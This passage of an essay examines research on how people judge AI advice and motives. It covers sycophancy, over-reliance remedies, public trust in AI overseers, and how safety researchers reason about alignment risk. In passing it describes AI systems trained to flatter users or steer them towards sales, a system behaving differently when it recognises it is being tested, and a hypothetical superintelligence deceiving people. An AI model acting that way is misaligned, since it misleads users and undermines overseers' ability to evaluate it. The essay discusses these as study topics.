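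These opinions had some effect on people's answers. Cefala and colleagues used a separate survey to work out which answers suited each person's position on a topic. In the first round, people were right 18 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their position than when it didn't. In the second, they were 3.6 points less likely to change an answer that suited them than one that didn't. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but prior beliefs could also produce it, since someone who already believes that immigration is very high would tend to overestimate the number of Muslims. The researchers' model makes the same predictions whether the bias comes from preferences or prior beliefs, and they say they are agnostic about which matters more.

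People with higher cognitive ability did better overall. Each extra right answer on a 12-item reasoning test was associated with a quiz score about 1 point higher, out of 100, and each step up a five-step education scale with a score about 2 points higher. People with more ability or education also did better when the right answer went against their position. Those who did better on the reasoning test changed more of the answers that reports contradicted. That fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less vulnerable to wrong advice from the chatbot. In both cases, ability seems to have helped people judge information rather than simply making them more trusting or more sceptical.

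But ability didn't reliably reduce the 18-point gap, and on some topics the gap was larger among people with more ability. With each step of education, the gap was about 4 points larger on science questions and 4.5 points smaller on immigration. People with higher reasoning scores were also more inclined to favour welcome reports over unwelcome ones about science. Cefala and colleagues found that people with more ability tended to hold firmer positions on science, and suggest that these positions may be part of how those people see themselves. They might also hold firmer positions because they know more, in which case some of their resistance to an unwelcome report would be reasonable.

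The science results deserve some caution. There were only four science questions, two with right answers on each side. The finding about reports was only marginally significant in one analysis (p = .056). It became much stronger when the researchers left out people who had shown the opposite tendency, which makes a bias easier to find.

Overconfidence, measured as the score people thought they had got minus their actual score, had a narrower effect than the researchers had predicted. In the sample as a whole, it made no difference to how often people changed their answers. Among those who had guessed their score correctly or too high, people changed their answers about 1 percentage point less often for each question by which they overestimated their score. Confidence gained from a chatbot might likewise make people harder to correct, though neither Cefala and colleagues nor Marcoccia and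 colleagues tested that.

### Paying for accuracy and revealing mistakes

Since people sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes reject right advice, making them more suspicious of all advice would reduce the first error but increase the second. A good remedy would help them tell right advice from wrong. Warnings about sycophancy haven't clearly done this, and neither has showing people an AI system's reasoning.

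One option is to give people a stronger reason to be right. On the wish account, this should strengthen their accuracy goal, at least when the evidence leaves room for doubt. On the appearance account, it should help if it makes people look past the wording and they know enough to notice what is wrong. On the rational account, people who already trust a source for good reasons should keep following it, but they might check it more carefully if checking takes little effort.

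In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, financial incentives made people with AI 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate but hardly changed how often they declined to answer, raising that rate by at most 6 points. Both the incentives and the improvement in results were small. Based on the fourth experiment's figures, people with AI and money at stake would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

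Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback in an experiment with 450 people. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got no such rewards or feedback. Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a rough measure of how well they did alone.

| | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
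|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice, if consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice, if consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The last two rows are the most encouraging. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often but its right answers slightly more often, so they must have got better at telling the two apart, rather than merely learning that the chatbot was unreliable. They probably did this by checking the answers, which film viewers who had forgotten a detail couldn't do.

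People given money and feedback still accepted more than half of the wrong advice they asked for. They also got much better at solving puzzles alone, but the harm from wrong advice didn't clearly shrink. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 points lower than without it, compared with about 12 points lower in the group that got neither. This difference could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone. But the results suggest that money and feedback mainly improved people's reasoning in general, rather than their resistance to the chatbot in particular.

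Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback only together, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. On the rational account, feedback should matter more, because it tells people how often the chatbot is wrong. Feedback is also harder to provide than money, since someone has to know the right answers. A hospital could provide it by mixing old cases with known outcomes into its doctors' work. But a car buyer may not find out that she overpaid until she sells the car, after she has forgotten what the system said.

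An employer could instead hold people accountable for their decisions. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that people who were accountable for accuracy made fewer of the errors that come from following an automated aid. Tetlock's experiments suggest that an employer should announce this accountability before people see the advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Someone who writes down an answer before getting advice has something to compare the advice with. On the appearance account, this should help because she does some thinking before she reads a fluent paragraph that could impress her. On the rational account, it should help because it keeps her opinion independent, so she can learn something from a disagreement. On the wish account, it is less likely to help, since a buyer who loves the car may write down "reasonable" and then defend that answer.

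Marcoccia and colleagues were struck by how readily their participants deferred, because people in experiments on advice usually give it too little weight. But in the standard version of those experiments, as in Logg and colleagues' study, people make an estimate before they see the advice. The film participants didn't have to, which may explain some of the difference. People may also hold on more firmly to their own estimate of a weight than to a guess about a film they have never seen.

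Answering before seeing advice can make people less accurate when the advice is good. Cefala and colleagues' participants all answered first, and they ignored most of the reports that contradicted them. The study had no group that saw the reports before answering, so we can't tell how much of this resistance came from having committed to an answer. Still, an employer whose staff are less accurate than its AI system could lose more when they ignore good advice than it gains from their independent judgment.

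Deciding alone first doesn't guarantee independence either. The hiring managers in Chen and colleagues' study also did this, but they still used their extra information less when they could read the system's reasoning. An initial answer lets people notice a disagreement, but they still need a way to judge who is right.

### Considering the opposite

A reader can also ask what she would have thought of an argument if it had led to the other conclusion. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried this with supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who read studies on whether it deters murder. Participants became less biased when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Asking them to be fair and unbiased didn't help.

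This remedy fits the wish account best, since it makes people apply one standard to welcome and unwelcome conclusions. It also helps explain why good intentions aren't enough. Someone under the illusion of objectivity already thinks she is being fair, so asking her to be fair gives her nothing new to do.

If the appearance account is right, a good argument for the opposite conclusion should also make the first argument less persuasive, because it shows how easy it is to write a convincing paragraph for either side. The buyer could ask the system to argue that the car is overpriced. If the second paragraph is as convincing as the first, she has learned not to rely on either without figures she can check.

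On the rational account, the exercise helps only if it gives her evidence she didn't have. It may not be the best way to find such evidence, since random examples worked better than contradicting ones in Batista and Griffiths's number game. An AI system that can argue equally well for both sides may also make her doubt a correct verdict. The exercise helps a film viewer even less, because she can't learn the turtle's colour by thinking of reasons why it might not be green.

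### Pauses and optional advice

If people accept advice because they are in a hurry, making them wait might lead them to question it more. Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure in an experiment with 485 people, giving about half of them only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When people consulted a chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, those with the time limit followed it 72.3% of the time, and those without one 74.6%.

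The time limit did reduce accuracy. Without the chatbot, people solved 32.6% of the puzzles under time pressure and 46.9% when there was no time limit. Under time pressure, people who rejected wrong advice also failed more often to find the right answer. So having plenty of time helps people who are already suspicious, but it doesn't seem to make many people suspicious. A required pause might still work better than unlimited time, because people with no deadline can answer at once.

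In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI recommendations and explanations with three designs intended to make people think. One made people wait for the recommendation, another showed it only if they asked, and a third asked them to decide before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did.

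Later evidence raises doubts about showing advice only on request. In Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, people had to ask for the AI's answer, and in the fifth they saw it automatically, but the results were much the same. Having to ask couldn't protect people much, because they asked for the answer to nearly every question. Requiring people to ask may work better for puzzles like Shaw and Nave's, where people think they know the answer and often don't ask.

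Buçinca and her colleagues also found that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise trusted an ordinary chatbot more than the one that best resisted wrong claims. A hospital can require its staff to use a system they find tiresome, but a company that sells a chatbot to the public may lose customers to a chatbot that answers at once.

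## How the public judges what an AI system intends

Answering first or considering the opposite may help a buyer notice that an AI system's verdict is wrong, but neither shows her whether the system was acting in good faith. Suppose she learns that the system belongs to a website that earns a commission on every car sold through the site. Her husband thinks this is a reason to distrust the appraisal. She replies that a computer doesn't want anything, so it has no reason to mislead her.

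### From logic to good faith

In her reply, she reasons that the system is logical and so has no desires, that without desires it has no hidden motive, and that it must therefore have judged the price in good faith.

The first step is flawed because logic doesn't determine what someone uses it for. A chess program is highly logical, and every move it makes serves a single goal. A skilled swindler also reasons well. An AI system probably has no hunger, vanity or fear of poverty, but the reason to think so is how developers build it, not how well it reasons.

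A system can favour an outcome without having human wants. Developers train a system by rewarding some of its outputs over others. If the website's owners rewarded answers that led to a sale, the system would learn to write them. This can also happen when nobody plans it. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a system trained on those ratings will tend to agree. The buyer is right that the computer has no use for a commission, but the website's owners do, and they can use the system to earn one.

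An AI system can lack bad motives without acting in good faith. A stopped clock has no motives and still misleads people. If the system had no aims, it wouldn't be trying to deceive a buyer, but it wouldn't be trying to inform her either, so she would have to judge it by how reliable it has been.

Her reply is partly right. The system has no relative selling the car, and the seller can't bribe it, so someone choosing between the system and a dealer can reasonably rule out those motives. But she is wrong to also rule out the motives that come from training and ownership.

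### What "intends" means here

Many philosophers discuss what a system intends without settling whether it is conscious. They do this by taking what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals when that is the best way to predict and explain what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of why people see human qualities in AI, describes this stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to win and knows where the pieces are than by tracing the currents in its circuits.

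In this sense, the website's system intends to sell cars if it steers conversations towards a sale and finds another route when one is blocked. If the buyer worries about the mileage, it praises the service history, and if she can't afford the car, it suggests a loan. A system that aimed only to appraise cars would call the car overpriced whenever it was, regardless of the effect on the commission. We can look for either pattern of behaviour without deciding whether the system feels anything.

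Predicting a system's behaviour this way doesn't prove that it has anything like human intention. Freire and colleagues treat whether it does as a separate question. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

People also readily take the intentional stance. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

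Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often separate agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. The buyer confuses the two when she replies that the computer doesn't want anything. She is denying that it has experience, but a system needs only agency to pursue an aim that its users don't know about.

### An overseer without a bonus

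Other people reason as the buyer does, at least in part. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied what they call moral compliance, which means enforcing ethical rules that someone else has set. In their first experiment, participants read about an athletic shoe company that wanted its factories to treat workers ethically. Some read that a self-learning AI system called Evalu8 checked the factories, and others read that a company executive did. Both overseers had completed ethics training, and the description of their work was identical.

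Participants rated how likely they were to buy the shoes on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.88 with the AI overseer and 4.53 with the executive. Students asked about milk and T-shirts showed similar differences. The largest gap came from an experiment about a bank, in which 299 people rated the overseer's conduct and their own interest in becoming customers (5.24 with the AI overseer and 4.21 with the human). They also thought the AI overseer was less likely to have ulterior motives (3.02, compared with 4.36 for the human).

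Participants had good reason to suspect the human. The researchers had told all of them that the company paid its executives according to its profits, so an executive who enforced the rules might lose money, while the AI system had no bonus to lose. But the executives' pay was the same in both versions of the story, so the executives also had a reason to choose or adjust an AI system that would overlook abuses. Nyilasy and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that people might trust the AI less if they thought a person was controlling it for unethical gain.

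The preference for AI was weaker once the executive was gone. In the last experiment, 302 Americans used a slider to say whether a person called Everett (0) or the AI system Evalu8 (100) would produce more ethical outcomes. The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing rules, which is close enough to the midpoint for chance to explain the difference, and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because participants chose between two candidates instead of rating one. Still, some of the AI system's earlier advantage may have come from the executive's bonus.

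When asked to explain their answers, 35% of participants considering enforcement said that AI lacks ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering who should set the rules.

People also changed their minds about an AI system's motives when they had evidence against it. In an experiment with 601 participants, researchers told some that the overseer had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines.

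| Average rating out of 7 | AI overseer | Human overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Ulterior motives, no information about the past | 2.89 | 3.64 |
| Ulterior motives, past misconduct | 4.84 | 5.34 |
| Intention to buy, no information about the past | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| Intention to buy, past misconduct | 3.49 | 3.19 |

The news of misconduct raised suspicion of the AI overseer by almost two points, about as much as it raised suspicion of the human. Participants suspected an AI system with a bad record more than a person with no record. They seem to have presumed that the AI system was innocent until they learned otherwise, as the rational account would predict. If they had thought that a thing without desires can't have ulterior motives, we would expect them to have attributed the misconduct to a malfunction.

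This experiment was inconclusive about whether suspicion of human motives causes the preference for AI, which Nyilasy and colleagues had hoped to confirm. Their theory predicted that people who knew both overseers had bad records would no longer prefer the AI system, but the preference stayed the same size. However, these participants still suspected the human more, by 0.50 points instead of 0.75, and a change that small could hardly have had a measurable effect on what they wanted to buy. The evidence for the explanation is therefore mostly correlational. People who suspected the overseer less also thought better of the company.

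### Discrimination without dislike

People who presume that a machine has no bad motives can also react less strongly when it does harm. For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a technology company that hired almost no women for its engineering jobs. An audit traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources specialist had rated applications from one to five stars and systematically given women fewer stars than men.

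In the main experiment, 770 Americans rated their agreement with statements about the case from 0 to 100.

| Average agreement | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| It or the person was prejudiced | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| It or the person intended not to hire women | 54.1 | 74.8 |
| Participant felt outraged by the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |

The difference in outrage wasn't statistically significant among the first 240 participants (p = .098), so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. The difference was clear in the full sample. They also found it in five further experiments on discrimination by race, age or gender, one with 1,503 participants in the UK.

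An experiment with 230 people shows how strongly people associate machines with fairness. Even after reading that an algorithm had marked women down, participants rated it about twice as objective as a human who had done the same (51 against 25).

On average, participants still leaned towards agreeing with statements such as that the algorithm was sexist or disliked women, giving it a prejudice rating of 59. Some may have meant only that its results were sexist, but others may have thought the algorithm itself was prejudiced against women.

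Whether people are wrong to feel less outrage at a biased algorithm than at a biased person depends on what outrage is for. If it is a response to ill will, less of it makes sense, because an algorithm trained on past hiring decisions can learn to mark women down without disliking them. Amazon once developed a hiring algorithm that penalised phrases such as "women's chess club captain", though the company says it never used the algorithm. If outrage serves to get an injustice corrected, the difference is harder to justify, because the rejected women lose the same jobs either way and prejudiced people may have made the past decisions that the algorithm copied.

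The effect on the company that uses the algorithm is less consistent. In one experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after revealing the discrimination. At first, participants were angrier with the company if it used an algorithm to screen applicants (23.6 against 11.4). Learning of the discrimination increased their anger less in that case, and afterwards outrage at the two companies was similar (64.5 and 60.2, not a significant difference). Participants in another experiment compared the companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly for discriminating. They also gave it less credit if its algorithm had led it to hire more women than its rivals. People were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

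Knowing more about AI may not help people judge what it intends. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI than other Norwegians were less outraged when an algorithm was to blame than when a person was. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable showed no such difference. The more knowledgeable group may have been thinking of how an algorithm picks up bias from its data, which is a sound reason not to accuse it of hatred. Although they were less outraged at the algorithm, they were about as likely to want the company to apologise, investigate and hire more women as when a person was to blame.

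People can also judge an algorithm by who made it. In another of the experiments, participants were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created it. So the buyer might respond the same way if she knew who had trained the website's system and what they had rewarded it for.

None of these participants stood to gain from believing that a machine was innocent, so the wish account doesn't explain the results well. They seem to have relied on a general belief about machines, similar to the machine heuristic but about motives instead of accuracy.

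### One chatbot, three descriptions

If such a belief can shape judgements about motives, changing people's expectations should change how much they trust the same system. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked with a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour, then decided whether they would recommend it to a friend.

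The researchers first told one group that the chatbot cared about its users' well-being, a second that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. All three groups used the same two chatbots. About half of the participants used one based on OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s.

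The GPT-3 users gave these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| What people had been told | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Gives effective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is caring | 5.13 | 5.24 | 4.52 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.65 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.58 |

A sentence or two of description therefore changed trust by 1.3 points. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so no group had more reason than another to hope for a caring chatbot, but the groups expected different things. This is good evidence that expectations can affect judgements of a system's motives without wishful thinking.

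Participants may also have been reasonable to rely on the description they were given. The people running an experiment should know something about the chatbot in it, and half an hour of conversation reveals little about hidden motives. The danger is that a company can write such a description too, and has an interest in calling its product caring.

People gave ELIZA low trust ratings whatever they had been told about it or expected from it. The averages were between 1.8 and 2.0 across descriptions, and the differences weren't significant. ELIZA often said things that made no sense. A system apparently has to seem competent before people's ideas about its motives make much difference to their trust.

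MIT News reports that 88% of participants told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. It suggests that people may try to see the good in AI as they do in each other. That would be a kind of wishful thinking, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. Participants may have already had a favourable opinion of chatbots, or taken the chatbot's friendliness as evidence against the warning that it was manipulative. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that the warning may have made people suspicious in general, which could include suspicion of the warning itself.

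The researchers also describe a feedback loop in which people who think a chatbot is caring write to it more warmly, it replies more warmly, and this seems to confirm their opinion. The study's supplementary data support this more clearly for distrust than for trust. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, both sides of the conversation became more negative over time on two measures of tone. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became significantly more positive on only one measure, and the users' messages did not on either. The researchers grouped people by the beliefs they reported after the conversation, so the tone of the conversation could also have shaped those beliefs.

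### When people have a stake in the answer

Politics gives people stronger reasons to want a particular judgement about AI. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, studied attitudes towards using AI to help make policy. Both liberals and conservatives accepted AI more readily, and considered it more impartial, when the policy in question leaned towards the other side. They seem to have liked AI better where it might disrupt a policy they opposed. The pattern didn't extend to every other kind of policy adviser.

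Cornil and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and it seems to be, since a system doesn't become more impartial because somebody dislikes the policy it is about to review. But the results could also come from expectations. A liberal may believe that a conservative policy exists because of biased politicians. An AI system would seem impartial to her by comparison, and she would expect it to recommend a change. If the policy leaned liberal, she would think that fair-minded people had written it and that an impartial system would have less to correct.

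Nyilasy and colleagues report that Castelo (2024) found people more willing to use algorithms where they see human decision-makers as corrupt, because they expect the algorithms to reduce corruption. Someone could expect this whether or not she would benefit.

Changing the direction of a policy changes both what partisans hope for and what they believe about the people in charge, so it doesn't show which of the two explains their judgments. The finding that people consider flattering chatbots unbiased is ambiguous in the same way, because flattery both pleases people and fits what they already think.

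Loneliness may offer a cleaner test, because experimenters can briefly make people feel lonelier without telling them anything about machines. Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed in 2007 that people see human qualities in things partly because they want company and partly because they want to understand and predict their surroundings. In 2008, they reported that lonelier people attributed more of a mind to gadgets. They also reported that making people feel isolated led them to describe pets in more human terms and express more belief in supernatural beings.

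The experiments that induced loneliness come closer to isolating the effect of a wish than a comparison of liberals and conservatives does. However, they tested whether people see a mind, not whether people think it means well. A lonely person has a reason to want the mind she sees to be friendly, but researchers would need to test that directly. The correlation between loneliness and how people see their gadgets could also have other explanations, such as lonely people spending more time with them. The earlier failure to replicate the effect of recalling a loss of control is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that relies on a brief change of mood.

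People may also judge a system's intentions by how things turned out for them. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings in a simulation. A robot entered each building first and advised them whether to wear protective gear. Everyone who worked with the same version of the robot got the same sequence of right and wrong advice, so differences in their results came from their own choices.

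People who made more correct choices thought better of the robot's character. For example, they agreed more strongly that it was concerned about their welfare. In the first experiment, with 199 people in this analysis, the researchers' statistical model implies that someone who chose correctly 90% of the time would rate the robot's benevolence about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than someone who chose correctly 70% of the time. The model adjusts for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice.

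Gurney and colleagues think that people's feelings about their own results influenced their opinion of the robot. If so, a buyer whose car runs well for years may conclude that the website's system was honest, even if the system would have praised any car. But the study did not assign participants to do well or badly, so those who trusted the robot's intentions from the start may have paid more attention to its explanations and chosen better as a result.

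A stronger design would assign the stake by coin toss, as in the car-price experiment proposed earlier. An AI arbitrator would split a sum of money between two players, giving the same decision and reasons in every session. The coin toss would decide which player each participant is, and participants would then rate whether the arbitrator acted in good faith. If the winners rated it more honest than the losers did, their stake in the decision would be the most likely cause. Researchers would still have to determine whether the stake affected ratings because winners wanted to think the decision was fair or because the outcome put participants in a good or bad mood.

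### Mistaking a fault for malice

People can also be too suspicious of an AI system. Suppose the buyer's neighbour visits the website and sees that its estimate for a car has risen by €200 since the morning. He concludes that the system has noticed his interest and is trying to get more money out of him. But the estimates were wrong all day because an overnight update had failed, and some were too high while others were too low.

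One explanation for mistakes like his is that people detect agents too readily. Freire and colleagues describe an argument by Justin Barrett, a psychologist of religion, that this tendency helped our ancestors because failing to notice a predator could be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one did little harm. Epley's theory suggests that people also have a stronger reason to look for an explanation when a machine behaves unpredictably, and a hostile intention is a simple one.

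The neighbour can be cautious without believing that the system is hostile. Suppose a dishonest estimate would cost him €2,000, while looking up similar cars would take €20 worth of his time and reveal the dishonesty. Looking them up is worthwhile if the chance of dishonesty is more than 1%. If the chance is 2%, he should check the estimate even though the system is almost certainly not trying to cheat him.

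The way an AI system is described can affect people's fears as well as their trust. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with a total of 2,702 people. The researchers described an AI system as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both, or neither. Describing it as autonomous made people see AI as more threatening. Describing it as sentient had a smaller and inconsistent effect. People can therefore fear a machine without imagining that it has feelings. They seem to worry more about agency than experience, which is reasonable if they are judging what a system might do.

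People can see AI as a threat without thinking it malicious, and surveys often don't distinguish between these views. Pauketat and colleagues cite a representative survey from 2021 in which 51% of American adults thought that AI might harm them personally, and 69% that it might harm people in the United States. In 2023, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Someone could give these answers because she expects AI systems to turn against people, to be misused by companies or governments, or to fail at something important. The figures show widespread fear, but not how many people think that AI systems intend harm.

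The neighbour could check whether the errors run mostly in one direction. Faults like the failed update push estimates both up and down, while a system that aims to sell cars should err mainly in the direction that helps sales. But errors in one direction don't prove an aim. A system trained on old prices might undervalue every car because prices have since risen, and Bigman's fictional algorithm marked women down though no one had told it to.

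Better evidence would be that the system changes its methods to get the same result. The neighbour could ask about the same car twice, saying once that he might buy it through the website and once that he has already bought it elsewhere. If the estimate shifts in the website's favour only when a sale is possible, and this still happens with other cars and different wording, he has grounds to say the system is steering him. He would still have to find out whether its owners planned this or it developed in training.

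A car buyer who wrongly decides that an AI system is malicious may reject good advice and pay more for a car elsewhere. The same mistake could lead the people responsible for a system to choose the wrong remedy. A company that thought its hiring algorithm hated women might replace it with a new one trained on the same past decisions.

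## How developers and safety researchers judge what an AI system intends

Developers and safety researchers have better evidence of what an AI system intends than people outside the field do. They can read its written reasoning, test it in thousands of invented situations and check what its training rewarded. But they still have to infer its aims from its behaviour, and a system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

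Developers and safety researchers also get little feedback on their judgments. In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposing views of expert intuition, agreed on when to trust it. The subject must have stable patterns, and the expert needs plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions. Someone predicting the goals of a far more capable AI system has no earlier cases to practise on and may wait years to find out whether she was right.

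Experts also have a personal stake in what they conclude about an AI system. An engineer may own shares in a company that would lose money if it judged its new model too dangerous to sell. A researcher who has warned of disaster for ten years would find it awkward to announce that the danger was small.

### Whether small biases add up

Some safety researchers argue that small biases can become large under these conditions. A person who favours a conclusion may frame the question to suit it, read more of the evidence for it, judge that evidence less critically, remember it better and listen to colleagues who do the same. The researchers argue that these biases multiply because each stage starts from the result of the last.

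In one rough calculation, each stage of motivated reasoning multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion by some factor. For someone who is careful about what she reads, the factors are 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for choosing evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for remembering it, or about 1.7 in total. If her colleagues inflate the odds by the same factor again, the total rises to 2.9. Allowing for biases that pull in different directions lowers it to 2.3, which is enough to turn a 50% chance into about 70%. For someone who isn't careful about what she reads, the same method turns 50% into about 87%.

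The research behind these factors doesn't support such precise figures. The 1.12 comes from experiments in which people typically rated the quality of arguments 8% to 16% higher when they agreed with them, but a 12% higher rating doesn't mean the argument shifts anyone's odds by 12%. The factor of 1.9 for choosing evidence, used for people who don't take care, comes from a 2009 review by William Hart and colleagues. They found that the odds of people choosing an article were nearly twice as high when it matched their views. How much that changes a belief depends on how many articles people read and whether they allow for how they chose them. The factors for framing and for colleagues are guesses.

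This calculation may also count some of the bias twice. In an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006), knowledgeable people with strong opinions spent longer on arguments against their own side, mostly thinking of objections. Their low ratings of those arguments therefore already reflected which facts came to mind, so multiplying by a separate factor for memory overstates the total bias.

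No study has measured the combined effect, and the biases at each stage might not multiply. In Little's model, a wish adds weight to the conclusion only once, however many steps lead there. The weight of 1.2 estimated from Thaler's results raised a 50% chance to 55%, but it would raise it to 81% if it applied separately at eight stages. Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by randomly giving people a stake in the conclusion and comparing the bias after one step of reasoning with the bias after many.

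Biases compound when a forecaster multiplies probabilities. Suppose six things must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of disaster is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. A slightly more worried forecaster who puts each chance at 70% gets about 12%.

Framing can matter even more. If six things must all go right to avoid a disaster, and each has a 60% chance, the chance of disaster is 95%. Two well-known estimates from 2022 used opposite framings. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps towards disaster and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well and put the risk above 90%. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about the facts, but someone who has only used one framing may not realise how much of her confidence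 comes from it.

### The argument that a rational AI would be good

The buyer thought that a logical system must be acting in good faith. A more careful argument reaches a similar conclusion about very intelligent systems:

1. Some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent reasoner would discover which things are good, as it would discover truths of mathematics.
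3. A fully rational agent does what it sees it has most reason to do.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent and rational AI would do good even if its developers had trained it to do something else.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example that seems to show that goals themselves can be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, then a machine's goal of filling the world with paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, might be irrational too.

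The usual reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine might understand perfectly why people value happiness but use that knowledge only to predict their behavior. Bostrom argues that a strong enough built-in desire could keep an agent on any course of action, however intelligent it was. On this view, moral truths may exist, but knowing them wouldn't necessarily change what the machine wants.

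Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objects that a superintelligent machine devoted to making paperclips would have mastered moral philosophy better than any human, if only to deceive people, yet would never use it to question that goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. His objection has some force because the orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds could exist, and training on human writing may still be unlikely to produce such a mind. Defenders of the rational-AI argument add that evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people have reasoned their way out of some of the impulses it gave them. But that example should also worry developers, because it shows that a mind can end up with aims it was never selected to have.

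Parfit's example also weakens the argument it seems to support. The man already knows that pain hurts as much on a Tuesday, so being cleverer wouldn't correct any mistake of his. We can still call him irrational, but then being rational includes caring about the right things, and we can't assume that being intelligent is enough for that. Some moral realists accept this. They think that reasoning makes beliefs more coherent, but that coherent beliefs can still be wrong about what matters.

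Even if the argument is sound, developers might not get what they want. A machine that discovered the moral truth might conclude that people should give up most of what they own, and so be good without being aligned. The argument also needs all three steps, so someone who thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should be only 51% confident in the conclusion.

Wishful thinking could influence someone who believes that a sufficiently rational machine would be moral. She might assume that the machine will discover the morality she already holds, or treat a 51% chance as a certainty. But the argument doesn't depend on wishful thinking. Immanuel Kant held that wrongdoing was contrary to reason long before there were AI companies to defend. Someone drawn to the argument can ask whether she would find it as convincing if she expected the machine to condemn her way of life. A researcher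 whose work matters only if alignment is difficult could likewise ask why she finds the orthogonality thesis so obvious.

### Charges of bias on both sides

The essay *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026) argues that many people who build AI or work on its safety assume what they hope for. When asked whether humans would be powerless beside superintelligent machines, they answer that an aligned AI would care about human agency. They respond similarly to worries about democracy. The essay compares this to promising that the right dictator would solve every political problem, and suggests that the idea of an aligned superintelligence may be incoherent and come from motivated reasoning.

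The complaint is valid against anyone who uses "aligned" to mean "certain to have good effects". By that definition, an aligned AI can't do harm, but the definition doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular system is aligned. If "aligned" means only that a system pursues what its developers or users intend, the answers to the same worries are more informative, though some are unwelcome. For example, a system aligned with a dictator would help the dictator. The accusation about motives is weaker, since people also argue in circles because they are careless or repeat what they have heard.

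Other critics of the optimists say that optimism is convenient, because companies earn more if their models are safe to sell and everyone would worry less if the problem solved itself. Critics of the pessimists reply that some organisations studying AI risk depend on donors who think that the problem is hard and that these researchers have insights the rest of the field lacks. A simple solution, they argue, would threaten the researchers' income and status.

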